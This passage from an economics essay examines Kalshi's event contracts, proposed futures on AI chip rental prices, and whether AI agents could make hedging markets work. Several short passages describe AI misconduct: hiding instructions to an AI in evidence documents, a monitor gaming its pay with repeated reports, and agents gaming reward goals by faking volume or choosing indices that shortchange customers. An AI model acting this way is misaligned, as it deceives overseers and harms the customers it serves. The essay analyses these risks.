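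Speculators help hedgers only if they trade the hedgers' contract or a close substitute. For mortgage lenders, Treasury bond futures were a close substitute. A market in football bets can be just as busy and would pass Telser's test as easily, but it doesn't protect a mortgage lender against a rise in interest rates.

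## What do event contracts and computing-power futures show?

Kalshi, an American exchange for event contracts, offers football bets and inflation contracts to the same customers, and it can add another contract for almost nothing. If useful contracts had been missing mainly because they were expensive to list, contracts on economic risks should have flourished there. Several exchanges want to launch futures on the rental price of AI chips, which would test a different explanation, that contracts fail when too few traders want to take one of the sides. House-price futures never had enough buyers, but companies on both sides of the chip rental market have large sums at stake.

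### Economic contracts on Kalshi

Kalshi opened in 2021, and its first contracts included ones on consumer prices and GDP growth. Diercks and colleagues list later contracts on unemployment, the Federal Reserve's interest rate, the chance of a recession and, from 2023, payrolls. They know of no other market that now provides a forecast of the next figures on GDP, payrolls, unemployment or core inflation (which leaves out food and energy).

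Most of these contracts pay $1 if a figure ends up above a stated level, which makes them very close to the claims that Arrow and Debreu imagined. The difference in price between contracts for two neighbouring levels gives the probability that the figure will fall between them. In July 2025, a contract that paid if the top of the Fed's target range was above 4% in December cost 40 cents, and the contract for above 4.25% cost 22 cents. The 18-cent difference implied an 18% chance that the target range would be 4% to 4.25%.

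Diercks and colleagues compared Kalshi's prices on the day of each release with the Bloomberg survey of economists, using data since 2022. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| Figure | Bloomberg survey | Kalshi median |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer price inflation | 0.081 | 0.063 |
| Core inflation | 0.070 | 0.080 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.109 | 0.107 |

Kalshi's error for consumer prices is about a fifth smaller, but the statistical evidence for this difference is fairly weak, and neither forecast is clearly better for the other two figures. On the day before every Fed meeting in the study, Kalshi's traders correctly identified the Fed's decision as the most likely result. Futures on the Fed's interest rate did slightly worse, but only because of the September 2024 meeting, when Kalshi's traders correctly favoured the larger of two possible cuts.

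Like the payroll auctions, Kalshi's prices show how likely an unusual result is. They also change every day. In early July 2025, they implied a nearly 40% chance that the American economy would grow by less than 1% that year, while the average forecast in a monthly survey was 1.4%.

Kalshi's prices slightly overstated the chances of high inflation and high unemployment. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if unemployment passes some level costs 22 cents but pays out only 20% of the time. Its buyers lose 2 cents on average, just as people who buy insurance lose money on average. Some of Kalshi's customers may therefore be hedging, although prices would look the same if customers were just too pessimistic.

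These contracts could protect only small sums for short periods. Most cover the next published figure or the current year, and according to Diercks and colleagues, no one could have more than $7 million at risk in one market. The contracts on extreme results, which someone afraid of a deep recession would most want to buy, are also thinly traded, so their prices can be out of date.

### What customers trade when listing is cheap

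Kalshi's customers mostly bet on sport. In data Chernikova cites for the 30 days before 20 November 2026, sports contracts and combination bets (parlays) made up about 85% of trading volume, while financial and economic contracts together made up less than 1%.

Ramsey and Gouker (2026), in *Parlays Propel Kalshi To Back-To-Back Volume Records To Open Football Season*, counted 2.16 million different combinations on one weekend in September, far more contracts than any exchange could have listed on a trading floor. These combinations made up 61% of that weekend's $4.89 billion of volume, and almost half of their volume came from bets with at least eleven parts. Trading on one game, between Dallas and the New York Giants, reached $113 million. Trading on the busiest Fed meeting that Diercks and colleagues recorded, a year earlier, had reached close to $100 million.

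These figures, like Kalshi's quarterly total, measure what contracts could pay out. A customer who buys 10,000 long-shot contracts at half a cent each adds $10,000 to the total but risks only $50. The trader on the other side has to put up the remaining $9,950.

Correcting for this raises the share of economic contracts only a little. Suppose combinations make up half of the volume at an average price of 5 cents, and everything else trades at around 50 cents. Then a category with 1% of the volume would have almost 2% of the money that buyers stake.

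Even a tiny share of Kalshi's volume can be large compared with earlier markets. At the pace of the third quarter of 2026, 1% of a month's volume would be about $470 million, whereas the average payroll auction in 2006 was worth about $9 million. Some of the $470 million would be bets on share indices and other financial prices, and the two markets may have measured volume differently. Still, people trade economic contracts on Kalshi in larger amounts than the banks running those auctions ever handled.

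### Who hedges and who loses

Institutions traded $26.3 billion on Kalshi in October 2026, about 42 times as much as in April, according to figures the company gave Chernikova. The number of institutional accounts that had traded rose from 312 to 822. The economist Eric Zitzewitz told Chernikova that some of these firms make markets, some quote prices for parlays, and the rest look for mistakes that small traders tend to make, such as paying too much for long shots. A firm can do all of this without having any risk to hedge.

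Chernikova also describes some trades that look like real hedges. In April 2026 Fathom Energy, a hedge fund that specialises in environmental markets, used a contract tied to California's auction of carbon allowances. The broker, Greenlight Commodities, had first approached its power and gas clients, expecting them to try a small trade on weekly gas storage figures, but none did. They probably had little use for a new contract because they could already hedge with natural gas futures. A contract on one carbon auction had no equally good substitute.

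Greenlight says all the trades it has arranged were genuine hedges, though it generally doesn't know what else its clients own. It had about five active clients, and a typical trade was worth $100,000 to $250,000. A $250,000 trade is about 0.001% of October's institutional volume.

Small businesses have found uses too. At a roundtable that the Council on Foreign Relations published as *Prediction Markets and the Public Interest*, a speaker who referred to "our weather markets" described an ice cream shop that hedged against the weather, and New York bars that hedged the cost of promotions during the Knicks' run to the basketball finals. Suppose a bar promises $5,000 of free drinks if the Knicks win, and a contract that pays $1 on a win costs 40 cents. The bar can buy 5,000 contracts for $2,000. If the Knicks win, the contracts pay for the drinks, so the promotion costs $2,000 either way.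 The hedge has no basis risk, but the bar could also have avoided the risk by not running the promotion, whereas the ice cream shop can't prevent a cold summer.

Ordinary customers lose money on the whole. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi’s Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* estimates that those who accepted prices quoted by others lost a net $583.5 million between July 2021 and mid-May 2026, largely to professionals. Much of this may be what they paid for entertainment, as in a casino. But the institute suggests that ordinary users do even worse in prediction markets than in traditional gambling.

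Kalshi's customers are also young. Finance Magnates' *Only $500K+ Traders Make Money on Prediction Markets, Report Finds* reports that about 24% are under 25, compared with roughly 7% at the two big online sportsbooks, though the data overrepresents active users. In August 2026 the New York City Council began investigating how Kalshi and three other platforms advertise, especially to young people. In preliminary findings of 24 November, it said that Kalshi users aged 18 to 20, who are too young to bet with New York's licensed online sportsbooks, had lost $8.9 million (Tupikova, 2026, *NYC Council Says Kalshi Users Aged 18 to 20 Lost $8.9m*). The Riverdale Press' *City council findings on prediction markets* (2026) adds that losses fell disproportionately on young people and on individual rather than institutional accounts. The Council has called a hearing for 14 December.

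### From small hedges to sports bets

HedgeStreet tried to build an exchange around hedging two decades earlier. Besides its $10 house-price bets, it offered small contracts on petrol prices, mortgage rates and inflation, so that households could insure against everyday costs. Few used them, and the exchange stopped trading in 2007.

That December, HedgeStreet was bought for about $6 million by IG Group, the British firm whose own house-price bets had failed by 2004. IG later renamed it Nadex. Under IG, the exchange sold mainly short-lived options on share indices, currencies and commodities, some expiring within minutes. The cryptocurrency company Crypto.com bought it in 2022 as part of a $216 million deal. In December 2024 the exchange listed contracts on sport, a few weeks before Kalshi did.

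So the same licensed exchange went from household hedges to sports bets in twenty years. Its owners had the usual reason to prefer contracts that people trade repeatedly. But HedgeStreet's hedges had already failed when IG arrived, so the bets came after hedgers had left and did not push them out.

### Does betting crowd out hedging or pay for it?

Betting could still crowd out hedging at Kalshi, because market makers have limited money. Suppose a firm earns half a cent on each dollar it sets aside to back its quotes on football. It can get the dollar back the same night and use it again the next day. On a contract for quarterly GDP, it may wait three months, so it would need to earn about 90 times as much on each dollar to do as well. The firm could close its GDP position early, but only if someone else wanted to trade. The exchange's staff also have more reason to work on parlays than on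 a contract that brings in little money.

The opposite view is that betting pays for a platform that hedgers alone could not support. An exchange needs a licence, software, a way to guarantee payments and connections to brokers. If Kalshi's fees roughly follow the money staked, economic contracts might bring in $2 of every $100 in fees, too little to pay for much of this. The Iowa Electronic Markets have offered event contracts since 1988 without relying on sports bettors, but as Contrary Research's *Are Prediction Markets Doomed to Fail?* explains, a university runs them as a non-profit source of data, and most of them are small.

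The record so far fits the second view better. Trading in Kalshi's market on Fed decisions was heaviest for the September 2025 meeting, months after sports contracts arrived. That is hard to reconcile with sports betting severely crowding out economic contracts, though it doesn't prove that sports bettors helped, because interest rates were also in the news.

The money from betting has not yet produced large or long-lasting hedges, however, and that income may not continue. Radde (2026), in *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July*, reports that combined trading on Kalshi and its rival Polymarket reached $53 billion in July 2026, up from $0.8 billion two years earlier. This growth has attracted competitors, and K&L Gates' *2026 Mid-Year Prediction Market Report* (2026) lists 12 exchanges that American regulators had approved since January 2025 and 14 more applications.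 A new exchange could offer only sports contracts and charge lower fees than Kalshi, leaving Kalshi less money to spend on its other contracts. Anger about young people's losses could also lead to rules that make Kalshi harder to run.

The forecasts are useful even if few people hedge. Anyone can look up the odds of a recession, and a market with less than 1% of Kalshi's volume is apparently big enough to produce them. Kalshi's economic contracts are therefore more useful for informing the public than for transferring risk.

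### Futures on the price of computing

Companies that build or run AI models often rent the chips they need by the hour. CME Group proposed futures on the rental prices of two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the newer B200, with an original launch date of 5 October (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*). The contracts follow indices from Silicon Data, which collects rental prices and uses them to calculate an hourly price per chip.

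Suppose a data-centre company has 1,000 H100s and rents each out for 8,000 hours a year. At $2.50 an hour, it earns $20 million. If it sells futures on those 8 million hours at $2.40 and the rental price falls to $1.75, it earns only $14 million from rentals but gains 65 cents an hour, or $5.2 million, on the futures. Its total is $19.2 million, the same as if it had rented out every chip at $2.40. An AI developer that needs to rent 8 million hours could buy the futures and fix its cost at $2.40 an hour.

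A separate index for each chip avoids a flaw of the median house price, which can move just because the mix of houses sold has changed. But a new chip arrives every year or two, and renters move to it. An exchange may have to build up trading in a new contract just as the old one becomes liquid.

Computing-power futures are hard to price because nobody can store computing time. If gold costs $4,000 an ounce and interest is 4%, a dealer can buy an ounce today and deliver it in a year for about $4,160 plus storage. The futures price can't rise far above that, because dealers would buy gold and sell futures until the price fell. But an hour that a chip sits idle is lost. If futures for next June trade at $3 an hour and computing costs $2.50 an hour now, a dealer can't buy hours now and deliver them in June. The dealer could rent chips for a whole year at a fixed rate, but would have to find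 customers for the other eleven months.

The futures price therefore depends on what traders expect, plus whatever they charge for the risk. That makes quoting prices riskier, but it doesn't have to prevent a market. Electricity is also expensive to store, yet companies trade electricity futures heavily. American grid operators run auctions and publish prices for specific locations throughout the day, while chip rentals have no comparable source of public prices.

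### Who would use them

The potential hedgers are on both sides. EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026) summarises the case made by an advocacy group linked to a cryptocurrency trading platform. Data-centre operators and their lenders suffer when rental prices fall. AI developers, and companies that run models for others, suffer when the price of tokens rises. (Tokens are the small units of text by which AI companies charge for the use of a model.)

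Chip rents and token prices can move separately. If better software lets a chip produce twice as many tokens an hour, tokens may become cheaper while chip rents stay the same. A company that pays by the token would only be cross-hedging if it bought chip futures, so the group also wants contracts on token prices.

Much of the industry may not need either contract. The largest technology companies own many of the chips they use, so a fall in rents lowers the value of their chips but also makes computing cheaper, much as a fall in house prices matters little to a homeowner who doesn't plan to move. Others rent chips for years at a privately negotiated price. Hedging would be most valuable to smaller data-centre companies that have borrowed to buy chips, and to developers that rent by the hour.

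The biggest companies could also distort the index. Sidley's *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) reports that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American futures regulator, sees opaque pricing and market concentration as obstacles. A large provider that has sold futures on 80 million hours would gain $8 million if it could push the index down by 10 cents on the day the contracts settle. Even without manipulation, the index can mislead, because many large deals are private and rents differ by location and length of contract. If the index falls to $1.75 but the data-centre company's customers will pay only $1.50, the company ends up with $17.2 million instead of $19.2 million.

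### The regulator's review

In August 2026, the CFTC requested public comment on what exchanges should consider before listing contracts on computing power. *Great Question. Let’s Break It Down* (Larsen, Littman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the request proposed no new rules. PYMNTS's *CFTC Prepares to Draft Rules for Trading Compute Derivatives Contracts* quotes CFTC chairman Michael Selig, who supported the idea, as saying that America "cannot win the AI race" without a strong market for such contracts.

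The CFTC was also reviewing CME Group's two contracts. In *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*, Bautzer (2026) reports that Terrence Duffy, CME Group's chief executive, objected to the long review when Kalshi already offered something similar. Duffy has an obvious interest in a quick approval, but the complaint is reasonable. An event contract on chip prices would match a data-centre company's losses as badly as an up-or-down contract on house prices matches a homeowner's. But big companies are likely to hold much larger positions in futures, so they would gain more by manipulating the index.

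By September it was clear that CME Group would miss its October date (The Information, *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*). The CFTC extended its review to 9 November, citing "novel or complex issues" and the consultation. In late October Duffy still hoped for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar 2026, *CME on Track for Record Year*). By then the CFTC had more than 100 responses to consider (Srinivasan 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*).

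### What could make the futures fail

Intermediaries seem to have reason to build this contract. Two other exchange operators, ICE and Architect, are developing rival versions (Chmiel 2026, *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*), and Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan have considered trading such futures, according to PYMNTS. Many investors also have strong opinions about AI. Unlike football bettors, they would trade the same contract as the hedgers, which should make it cheaper to use.

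Computing-power futures could also add risk. Simsek's model implies that a new contract adds the most risk when people disagree strongly, and few prices are as open to disagreement as next year's rent on an AI chip. If lenders to data centres also used the futures to bet on AI, they would lose on both the loans and the futures when rents fell.

Liquidity may be hard to achieve even though many firms are interested. The rival contracts use different price indices, so trading could split between them at first. Dealers can't store computing power, and some of their customers will know more than they do. For instance, a cloud company that plans to cut its prices could sell futures first. Small companies would have no such advantage, because their circumstances don't move a public index.

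The biggest uncertainty is probably how many companies would use the futures to hedge. Those with the most at stake can own their chips or sign long private deals instead, and those who most need a hedge may have little cash for margin. High trading volume would not show that companies were hedging, because speculators could account for nearly all of it. The CFTC's weekly reports on who holds the main futures contracts would be better evidence, because they separate companies that produce or use a commodity from funds that trade it. They could show whether data-centre companies and AI developers were using the futures to pass on their risk.

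## Could AI agents remove the obstacles?

A data-centre company that fears a fall in chip rents has finance staff to work out how many futures to sell. A household or a corner shop usually has nobody to do this, and hiring someone would cost more than most hedges are worth. When regional incomes varied by 3%, the swap between North and South was worth only $34 a year to a household. An hour with a financial adviser would cost several years of that benefit, while an AI agent might do the same work for a few cents.

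Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity* that AI agents may soon learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that the other side keeps its promises, all very cheaply. The title refers to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that these costs of using markets determine much of how an economy is organised. Agents would replace human brokers and advisers in some of this work, but they would also take on tasks that nobody would otherwise have attempted. Hadfield and Koh expect the same fall in costs to make markets more complete.

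Both papers express reservations. Shahidi and colleagues point out that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, which mostly didn't happen, partly because sellers found new ways to make prices hard to compare. A market can also clog when taking part requires less effort, as employers found when AI let people apply for far more jobs. Hadfield and Koh worry about agents' mistakes. If a million agents make random errors in judging their clients' need for flood cover, the errors cancel out and the price barely moves. But if the agents all run the same model and it overestimates that need, the price rises for everyone and no longer reflects what people want.

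### Finding a household's risks

To suggest a hedge, an agent has to know what would hurt a household and how much the household would pay to avoid it. Shahidi and colleagues describe an encouraging experiment in which online workers wrote a few sentences about the tasks they liked. A language model used these descriptions to rank a large set of tasks, and its rankings were more accurate than those people made themselves from smaller sets.

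Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested agents in a real market. Employees in six of the AI company's offices each brought in a book to give away and chatted briefly with its model, Claude, about what they like to read. Agents running on Claude then bargained with each other over the books. Each person also ranked ten books to test how well the agent predicted their preferences. The agent put two books in the same order as the person it represented 61% of the time, or for about 27 of the 45 possible pairs. Random guessing would get 22 or 23 right.

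Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) report in *The Market Is the Reward* that the 201 participants ended up with books that scored 0.55 overall on their own rankings, when the best attainable score was 0.89. Imprecise knowledge of people's preferences accounted for 85% of the shortfall. By that estimate, agents that understood their owners perfectly would have reached about 0.84 without trading any better. When Anthropic reran the markets with different models and instructions, the choice of model affected an agent's bargaining results more than the instructions did, so people with weaker agents may get worse deals.

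A better model would close only part of this gap. Shahidi and colleagues expect progress in AI to help mainly when an agent misunderstands what a person tells it, rather than when the person can't say what they want. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Annie Liang in which AI "clones" search for partners on people's behalf. When enough characteristics matter, a person does better by meeting just two candidates than by having clones search an unlimited population, even if the clones are only slightly inaccurate.

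Choosing hedges may be easier than choosing books, because leases, payslips and mortgage statements record many of the relevant facts. But the most important fact is sometimes a plan that nobody has written down. The family that sold one house to buy another in a similar market would have tripled its risk by selling futures on the first. An agent that had read the mortgage but didn't know about the move could easily recommend that hedge. A good agent would often advise people not to hedge, which would save them money but wouldn't create a market.

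### A personal basket of event contracts

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed that AI assemble hedges out of event contracts. In a post on 14 February 2026, quoted by the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, he complained that prediction markets were drifting towards sports bets and short-term bets on cryptocurrencies, with no lasting benefit to society. The Block's *Polymarket investor Vitalik Buterin says prediction markets need to stop catering to 'dumb opinions'* (2026) describes his alternative, in which an AI would choose a personal basket of contracts to offset the costs of housing, food and transport. Buterin thinks such baskets could eventually replace ordinary money and stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually against the dollar.

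Hedgers would fund these markets. According to *Vitalik Buterin Proposes Prediction Markets As Alternative To Stablecoins And Fiat*, they would accept small expected losses in return for less risk. For example, an owner of biotech shares might buy contracts on an election that could hurt the industry.

A hypothetical household earns and spends $36,000 a year, including $15,000 on rent, $9,000 on food and $6,000 on transport. Everyone expects all three prices to rise by 2% over the year, with a standard deviation of 3%. For each price, an exchange lists contracts that pay $1 if a city-wide index rises by more than 3%, 5%, 7% or 9%. These levels are two percentage points apart, so at each one the agent buys enough contracts to pay 2% of the household's yearly spending on that item. At each level, it therefore buys 300 contracts on rent, 180 on food and 120 on transport, for a total of 600.

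| Pays $1 if the index rises by more than | Fair price | Fair cost of 600 | Payout if all prices rise 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 37 cents | $222 | $600 |
| 5% | 16 cents | $96 | $600 |
| 7% | 5 cents | $30 | $0 |
| 9% | 1 cent | $6 | $0 |
| Total | | $354 | $1,200 |

If all three prices rise by 6%, the household spends $1,200 more than it expected, and the contracts pay $1,200. So an agent can build a reasonable hedge from yes-or-no contracts if someone lists them at enough levels.

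If fees and spreads add 2 cents to each of the 2,400 contracts, the household pays $48 more than the fair price. In the mean-variance model with γ at 3, removing the whole risk would be worth at most $34 a year, even if the three prices always moved together. The basket removes only about two-thirds of the variance, because the household still gains when prices rise less than expected. That makes it worth around $22, which is less than the $48 trading cost. If agents cut the cost to half a cent per contract, the household would pay only $12 above the fair price, and the basket would be worth buying, though for a net benefit of only about $10.

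A household would value protection against ten years of rising rents much more, because unexpected increases add up, but few event contracts last that long. Wages and state pensions also tend to rise with prices, which removes some of the risk before the agent buys anything. The rent contracts are based on citywide rents, so they pay nothing extra to a tenant whose landlord raises the rent by more than the city average.

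### Contracts written for one customer

An agent could avoid some of this basis risk by writing a contract for a single customer. An ice cream shop might want $200 for every July day on which the temperature at the nearest weather station stays below 20°C. A lawyer would charge more to draft that contract than the shop would gain from it.

Agents could also test a contract before anyone signs. Ukraine's warrants required it to pay for any year of fast growth, even if the economy was only partly recovering from a collapse. An agent that ran the payment formula through thousands of possible histories would have found this problem quickly, though a government desperate for a deal with its creditors might have signed anyway.

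After a contract is signed, somebody has to decide what happened. For the ice cream shop, a program can read the temperature, but many other events are open to dispute. In *Big Ideas 2026 Part 3*, the venture capital firm a16z predicts that language models could help settle disputed cases. Chen and colleagues are more cautious. They note that current models still struggle to check claims against company filings, and that a trader with money at stake could publish misleading evidence or hide instructions to the AI in a document. They would let agents gather the evidence and have people judge the disputed cases.

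Their simulation gives one reason for caution. Agents traded contracts on when datasets would be released, and a separate monitor supplied evidence. When the monitor was paid for each report instead of for new evidence, it filled the record with repeats. The average number of contracts settled wrongly rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulated market, out of up to 60.

Enforcement is another problem. Hadfield and Koh cite a study in which learning agents cooperated better once they could write formal contracts, but the simulation didn't let them back out. Real agents have no legal identity of their own. A law could make an agent's owner responsible for everything it signs, but courts are often reluctant to hold people liable for actions they couldn't have foreseen.

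Tailoring also splits traders among more contracts. In the example of the 1,000 firms, each pays $30 if they all use one contract. If agents write ten versions and 100 firms choose each, every firm would have to pay $300 for a hedge worth $100, so none would trade. An insurer could avoid this by selling the tailored contracts itself and hedging its combined exposure with one standard contract. It would then bear the basis risk its customers had avoided, and charge them for it.

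Two-party contracts also face an old bargaining problem. When a buyer and a seller each keep secret what a deal is worth to them, no voluntary set of rules can guarantee that every worthwhile deal goes through unless an outsider puts in money. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, surveys trading systems from the exchange floor to AI agents and concludes that impossibility results like this one still hold under each new technology, and that only their costs change.

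Smarter agents could make private information more damaging. Chen and colleagues point out that adverse selection destroys a market precisely when its participants reason correctly. Workers who can't judge their risk of losing their jobs may buy insurance at an average price, but those whose agents have read the company's accounts and their recent performance reviews will buy only if the price is good for them. If workers agreed to share these documents, an insurer's agent could use them to set a separate price for each worker, but those likely to lose their jobs would then have to pay close to the full cost of a loss they already expect.

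### Quoting prices in small markets

Most prediction markets are thinly traded unless the question is prominent, because "human liquidity follows human attention", as Chen and colleagues put it. Suppose a trader who costs $200,000 a year can follow 20 contracts. Each contract has to bring in $10,000 a year, which takes 2 million trades earning half a cent each. If an agent can follow a contract for $200 a year, 40,000 trades are enough. A market in one town's rents or one county's rainfall might get that many.

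The saving will be smaller if people have to supervise the agents, because a person who has to approve the quotes in every small market would still soon run out of attention. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, expects financial agents to work mostly within fixed limits and under human oversight in the near term.

Cheap labour also does not reduce losses to better-informed traders, which are the only source of the spread in Glosten and Milgrom's model. An agent that reads all the public news would lose less to customers whose only advantage is that they read it first. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that a language model's ability to predict share prices from company news has declined as more investors use such models. An agent would still lose to customers with private information, such as a cloud company that plans to cut its prices next week.

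A simple formula can quote prices without any intelligence. Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule sets the price of a "yes" contract at

e^(y/b) ÷ (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)) dollars,

where y and n are the numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts it has sold. The larger b is, the less each trade moves the price. The formula will always trade, and someone who starts it at 50 cents can never lose more than about 0.69 × b dollars.

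With b at 1,000, the sponsor can lose at most $693. A customer can buy 100 contracts for about $51, but a bar that wants 5,000 to cover its free drinks has to pay $4,314, or 86 cents each for contracts that started at 50 cents. With b at 50,000, the bar pays only about $2,560, but the sponsor could lose almost $35,000. An agent might reduce the expected loss by adjusting b as news arrives, which is roughly what Chen and colleagues propose, but someone still has to put up the money.

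Their simulation suggests that the money could be well spent. Perfect liquidity raised their measure of overall market performance by 0.37 when it was the first improvement made, while better information added only 0.09. When every other part of the market was already ideal, perfect liquidity added nothing and better information added 0.33. Information does little good until people can trade on it cheaply. But the simulated traders had no real risks to hedge.

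### Can agents learn from each other's trades?

Cheap quotes are more useful if trading moves the price towards the right answer. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested this with groups of three agents. Each agent received private clues about a yes-or-no question, and the clues together gave the answer. The agents then took turns trading a contract on the question. Hanson's formula set the price, so they could always buy or sell. Each agent had to use the price movements to work out what the others knew.

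Galanis used four levels of difficulty. At the easiest, an agent needed to infer only one other trader's clue. The hardest was a version of the dirty faces puzzle, in which each person can see every face but their own and knows that at least one is dirty. Someone who sees only clean faces knows at once that their own is dirty. Someone who sees one dirty face has to wait to see whether its owner reacts. If the owner doesn't react, the owner must see another dirty face, which can only be the observer's. With three dirty faces, the reasoning takes another step.

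In January 2026 Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets with eight models, most of them small. In the median market, the final probability of the right answer was close to 100% at the two easier levels, 73% at the third, and 50% at the hardest, which is no better than chance. At every level, a minority of markets ended with a high probability on the wrong answer.

In April Galanis ran another 576 markets with three of the strongest models then available, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They failed less often than less capable models had at the three easier levels, but about as often at the hardest. When they failed at the hardest level, they tended to leave the price near 50 cents instead of pushing it to the wrong extreme. A price near 50 cents would be less harmful to anyone relying on it.

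Galanis let some agents post public messages, gave some more rounds of trading, told some to think ahead, and told others what had happened in earlier markets, but none of these changes made a clear difference. The messages showed that the agents planned badly. They tended to hide their clues at first and reveal more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even in markets that ran for nine rounds, as if they thought the game was about to end.

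Developers have released stronger models since April, so the limit may have moved. It was already close to the human limit, since most people in similar experiments manage no more than two steps of this reasoning. A market in local rents is probably more like the easier levels, because each trader would know part of the answer and few would need to guess what others think about what others know. The experiment didn't test whether agents would keep such a market liquid, because the formula guaranteed that they could trade.

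### Bringing hedgers together

In the example based on Pagano's theory, a new contract fails if each firm expects fewer than 300 firms to join. Agents could solve this with conditional promises. Each of the 1,000 agents tells the exchange that its firm will trade if at least 299 others do. Once 300 have promised, they all start on the same day, and no firm risks paying $30,000 to trade alone.

People could make the same promises without AI, but someone would have to find a thousand small hedgers, explain the contract and collect their answers. With agents, this would take little effort. Agents may also be able to make more credible promises. Hadfield and Koh describe models in which programs that can read each other's code cooperate where people would have reason to cheat.

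Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, likewise expect agents to coordinate on a scale that people have never managed, and warn that this could put the whole economy at risk. Agents that coordinate to enter a market can also leave it all at once. If 750 of the 1,000 firms use the same model and its output leads them all to stop trading, the other 250 face a cost of $120 each, so they leave too.

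The kind of AI seems to matter. In simulations published in May 2026 by the ECB, the euro area's central bank, agents that learned by trial and error coordinated very well but were prone to something like bank runs. Agents based on language models joined such runs less often, but they behaved differently from one another and were hard to predict. They would therefore be safer in a crisis but perhaps harder to bring together in one new market. The simulations did not involve a futures contract, and the claim that agents would get one started is still untested.

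### What a capable agent still lacks

Whoever sells the household its basket must be able to pay out on it. The household pays $402 for the 2,400 contracts, including the 2 cents per contract that sellers charge above the fair price. If every index rises by more than 9%, the sellers owe $2,400, so an exchange that requires full payment in advance would make them deposit the other $1,998. For a million households, the deposits would total about $2 billion. If sellers could earn 4% on safe government debt and the exchange paid no interest on deposits, they would lose $80 in interest per household, more than the $48 they charge above the fair price.

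The exchange could pay interest, or accept smaller deposits from sellers it trusts, but someone would still have to bear the loss in a year of high inflation. All one million households would claim at once, so selling to more of them wouldn't spread the risk. Hadfield and Koh cite research on the "flash crash" of 2010, when shares lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes. Automated market makers were fast enough, but they had too little capital and could bear less risk than traditional ones, so they couldn't absorb the wave of selling.

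Agents also can't create the other side of a market. They could bring together 1,000 homeowners who want to sell the same house-price contract and still find no buyers. Even removing all trading fees wouldn't help if investors want more for taking the risk than any family will pay. Agents could search for people with the opposite risk, such as renters saving for a first home. This may be one of the most useful things they could do, but it wouldn't give those renters money for margin.

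Both sides also have to trust the index that determines who pays. AI makes it cheaper to build new indices, perhaps from millions of rental listings or photographs of crops. But an agent that can compare thousands of indices can also pick the one that looks relevant and pays its customers least. Borrowers would then have more reason for the suspicion that keeps indexed loans off the market in Hartman-Glaser and Hébert's model. Customers could have their own agents check the index against past prices. This would help with houses and rainfall, but less with chip rents, because the companies that sign the largest deals keep their prices private.

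## Would AI agents deepen the bias toward profitable products?

An agent that picks an index because contracts based on it pay customers the least may be doing what its owner rewards. Exchanges and banks already have reason to favour contracts that people trade often or overpay for. An agent rewarded for fees, volume or trading profit can test far more designs than a human team, so it should find more products that sell, whether or not they share any risk, though a wider search doesn't always produce worse products.

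### What a wider search finds

Suppose a builder tests a number of designs and launches the most profitable one. Part of each design's profit comes from useful protection, and customers gain a dollar for each dollar the builder earns this way. The rest comes from customers' mistakes, such as overpaying for long shots, and customers lose a dollar for each dollar the builder earns from these. Across all possible designs, both parts average zero and follow independent bell curves, with a standard deviation of $100,000 for protection and $200,000 for mistakes. (Either part can be negative, since a hedge may cost more to run than it earns, and customers sometimes catch a builder's pricing errors.)

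When a design's total profit is unusually high, each part's contribution is, on average, proportional to that part's variance. Here the part that comes from customers' mistakes has four times the variance of the other part, so on average it accounts for four-fifths of the winning design's profit.

| Designs tested | Builder's profit | From protection | From mistakes | Customers' net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
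| 10 | $344,000 | $69,000 | $275,000 | −$206,000 |
| 10,000 | $861,000 | $172,000 | $689,000 | −$517,000 |

The best of 10,000 designs protects customers better than the best of ten, but it also costs them much more. If the two standard deviations were swapped, the best of 10,000 would leave customers $517,000 better off. Searching more designs magnifies whichever part of profit varies more between designs.

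In finance that may well be the part that comes from mistakes. The value of protection is limited. If regional incomes vary by 3%, a contract on them can be worth at most $34 a year to the household in the earlier example, and a gambler can lose far more than that. An agent would also learn faster about bets, because a football contract settles the same night, while it takes ten years to find out whether a ten-year contract on regional income protected anyone.

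The builder could reward its agent for something better than profit, but such a goal is hard to specify. Chen and colleagues point out that agents can game a badly specified goal for a whole market, as they can any other reward. If an exchange rewarded its agent for the amount of risk transferred, the agent might have two accounts pass the same risk back and forth, much as traders faked volume at London FOX.

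A lot therefore depends on how well buyers can judge what they are offered. In the example, if buyers avoided half of their costly mistakes, the two parts of profit would vary equally and buyers would break even on average. If they avoided nine-tenths, the best of 10,000 designs would leave them about $363,000 better off.

The evidence on AI product design is indirect. Paperjam's *How GenAI could trigger the next financial crisis* reports that economists at the European Stability Mechanism, which lends to euro-area governments in difficulty, warn that complex financial innovations may outpace regulation. Their warning is a forecast rather than a documented case. Kalshi's millions of parlays show how many products an exchange can now offer, but they aren't evidence that an AI agent designed them. The most relevant experiments tested how agents bargain and trade.

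### Would buyers notice a worse deal?

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let agents running on Claude models buy and sell their belongings. Each employee had $100 to spend and talked to Claude for less than ten minutes about what they wanted. The agents then bargained in the office chat system without human help. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the one market whose trades the employees carried out.

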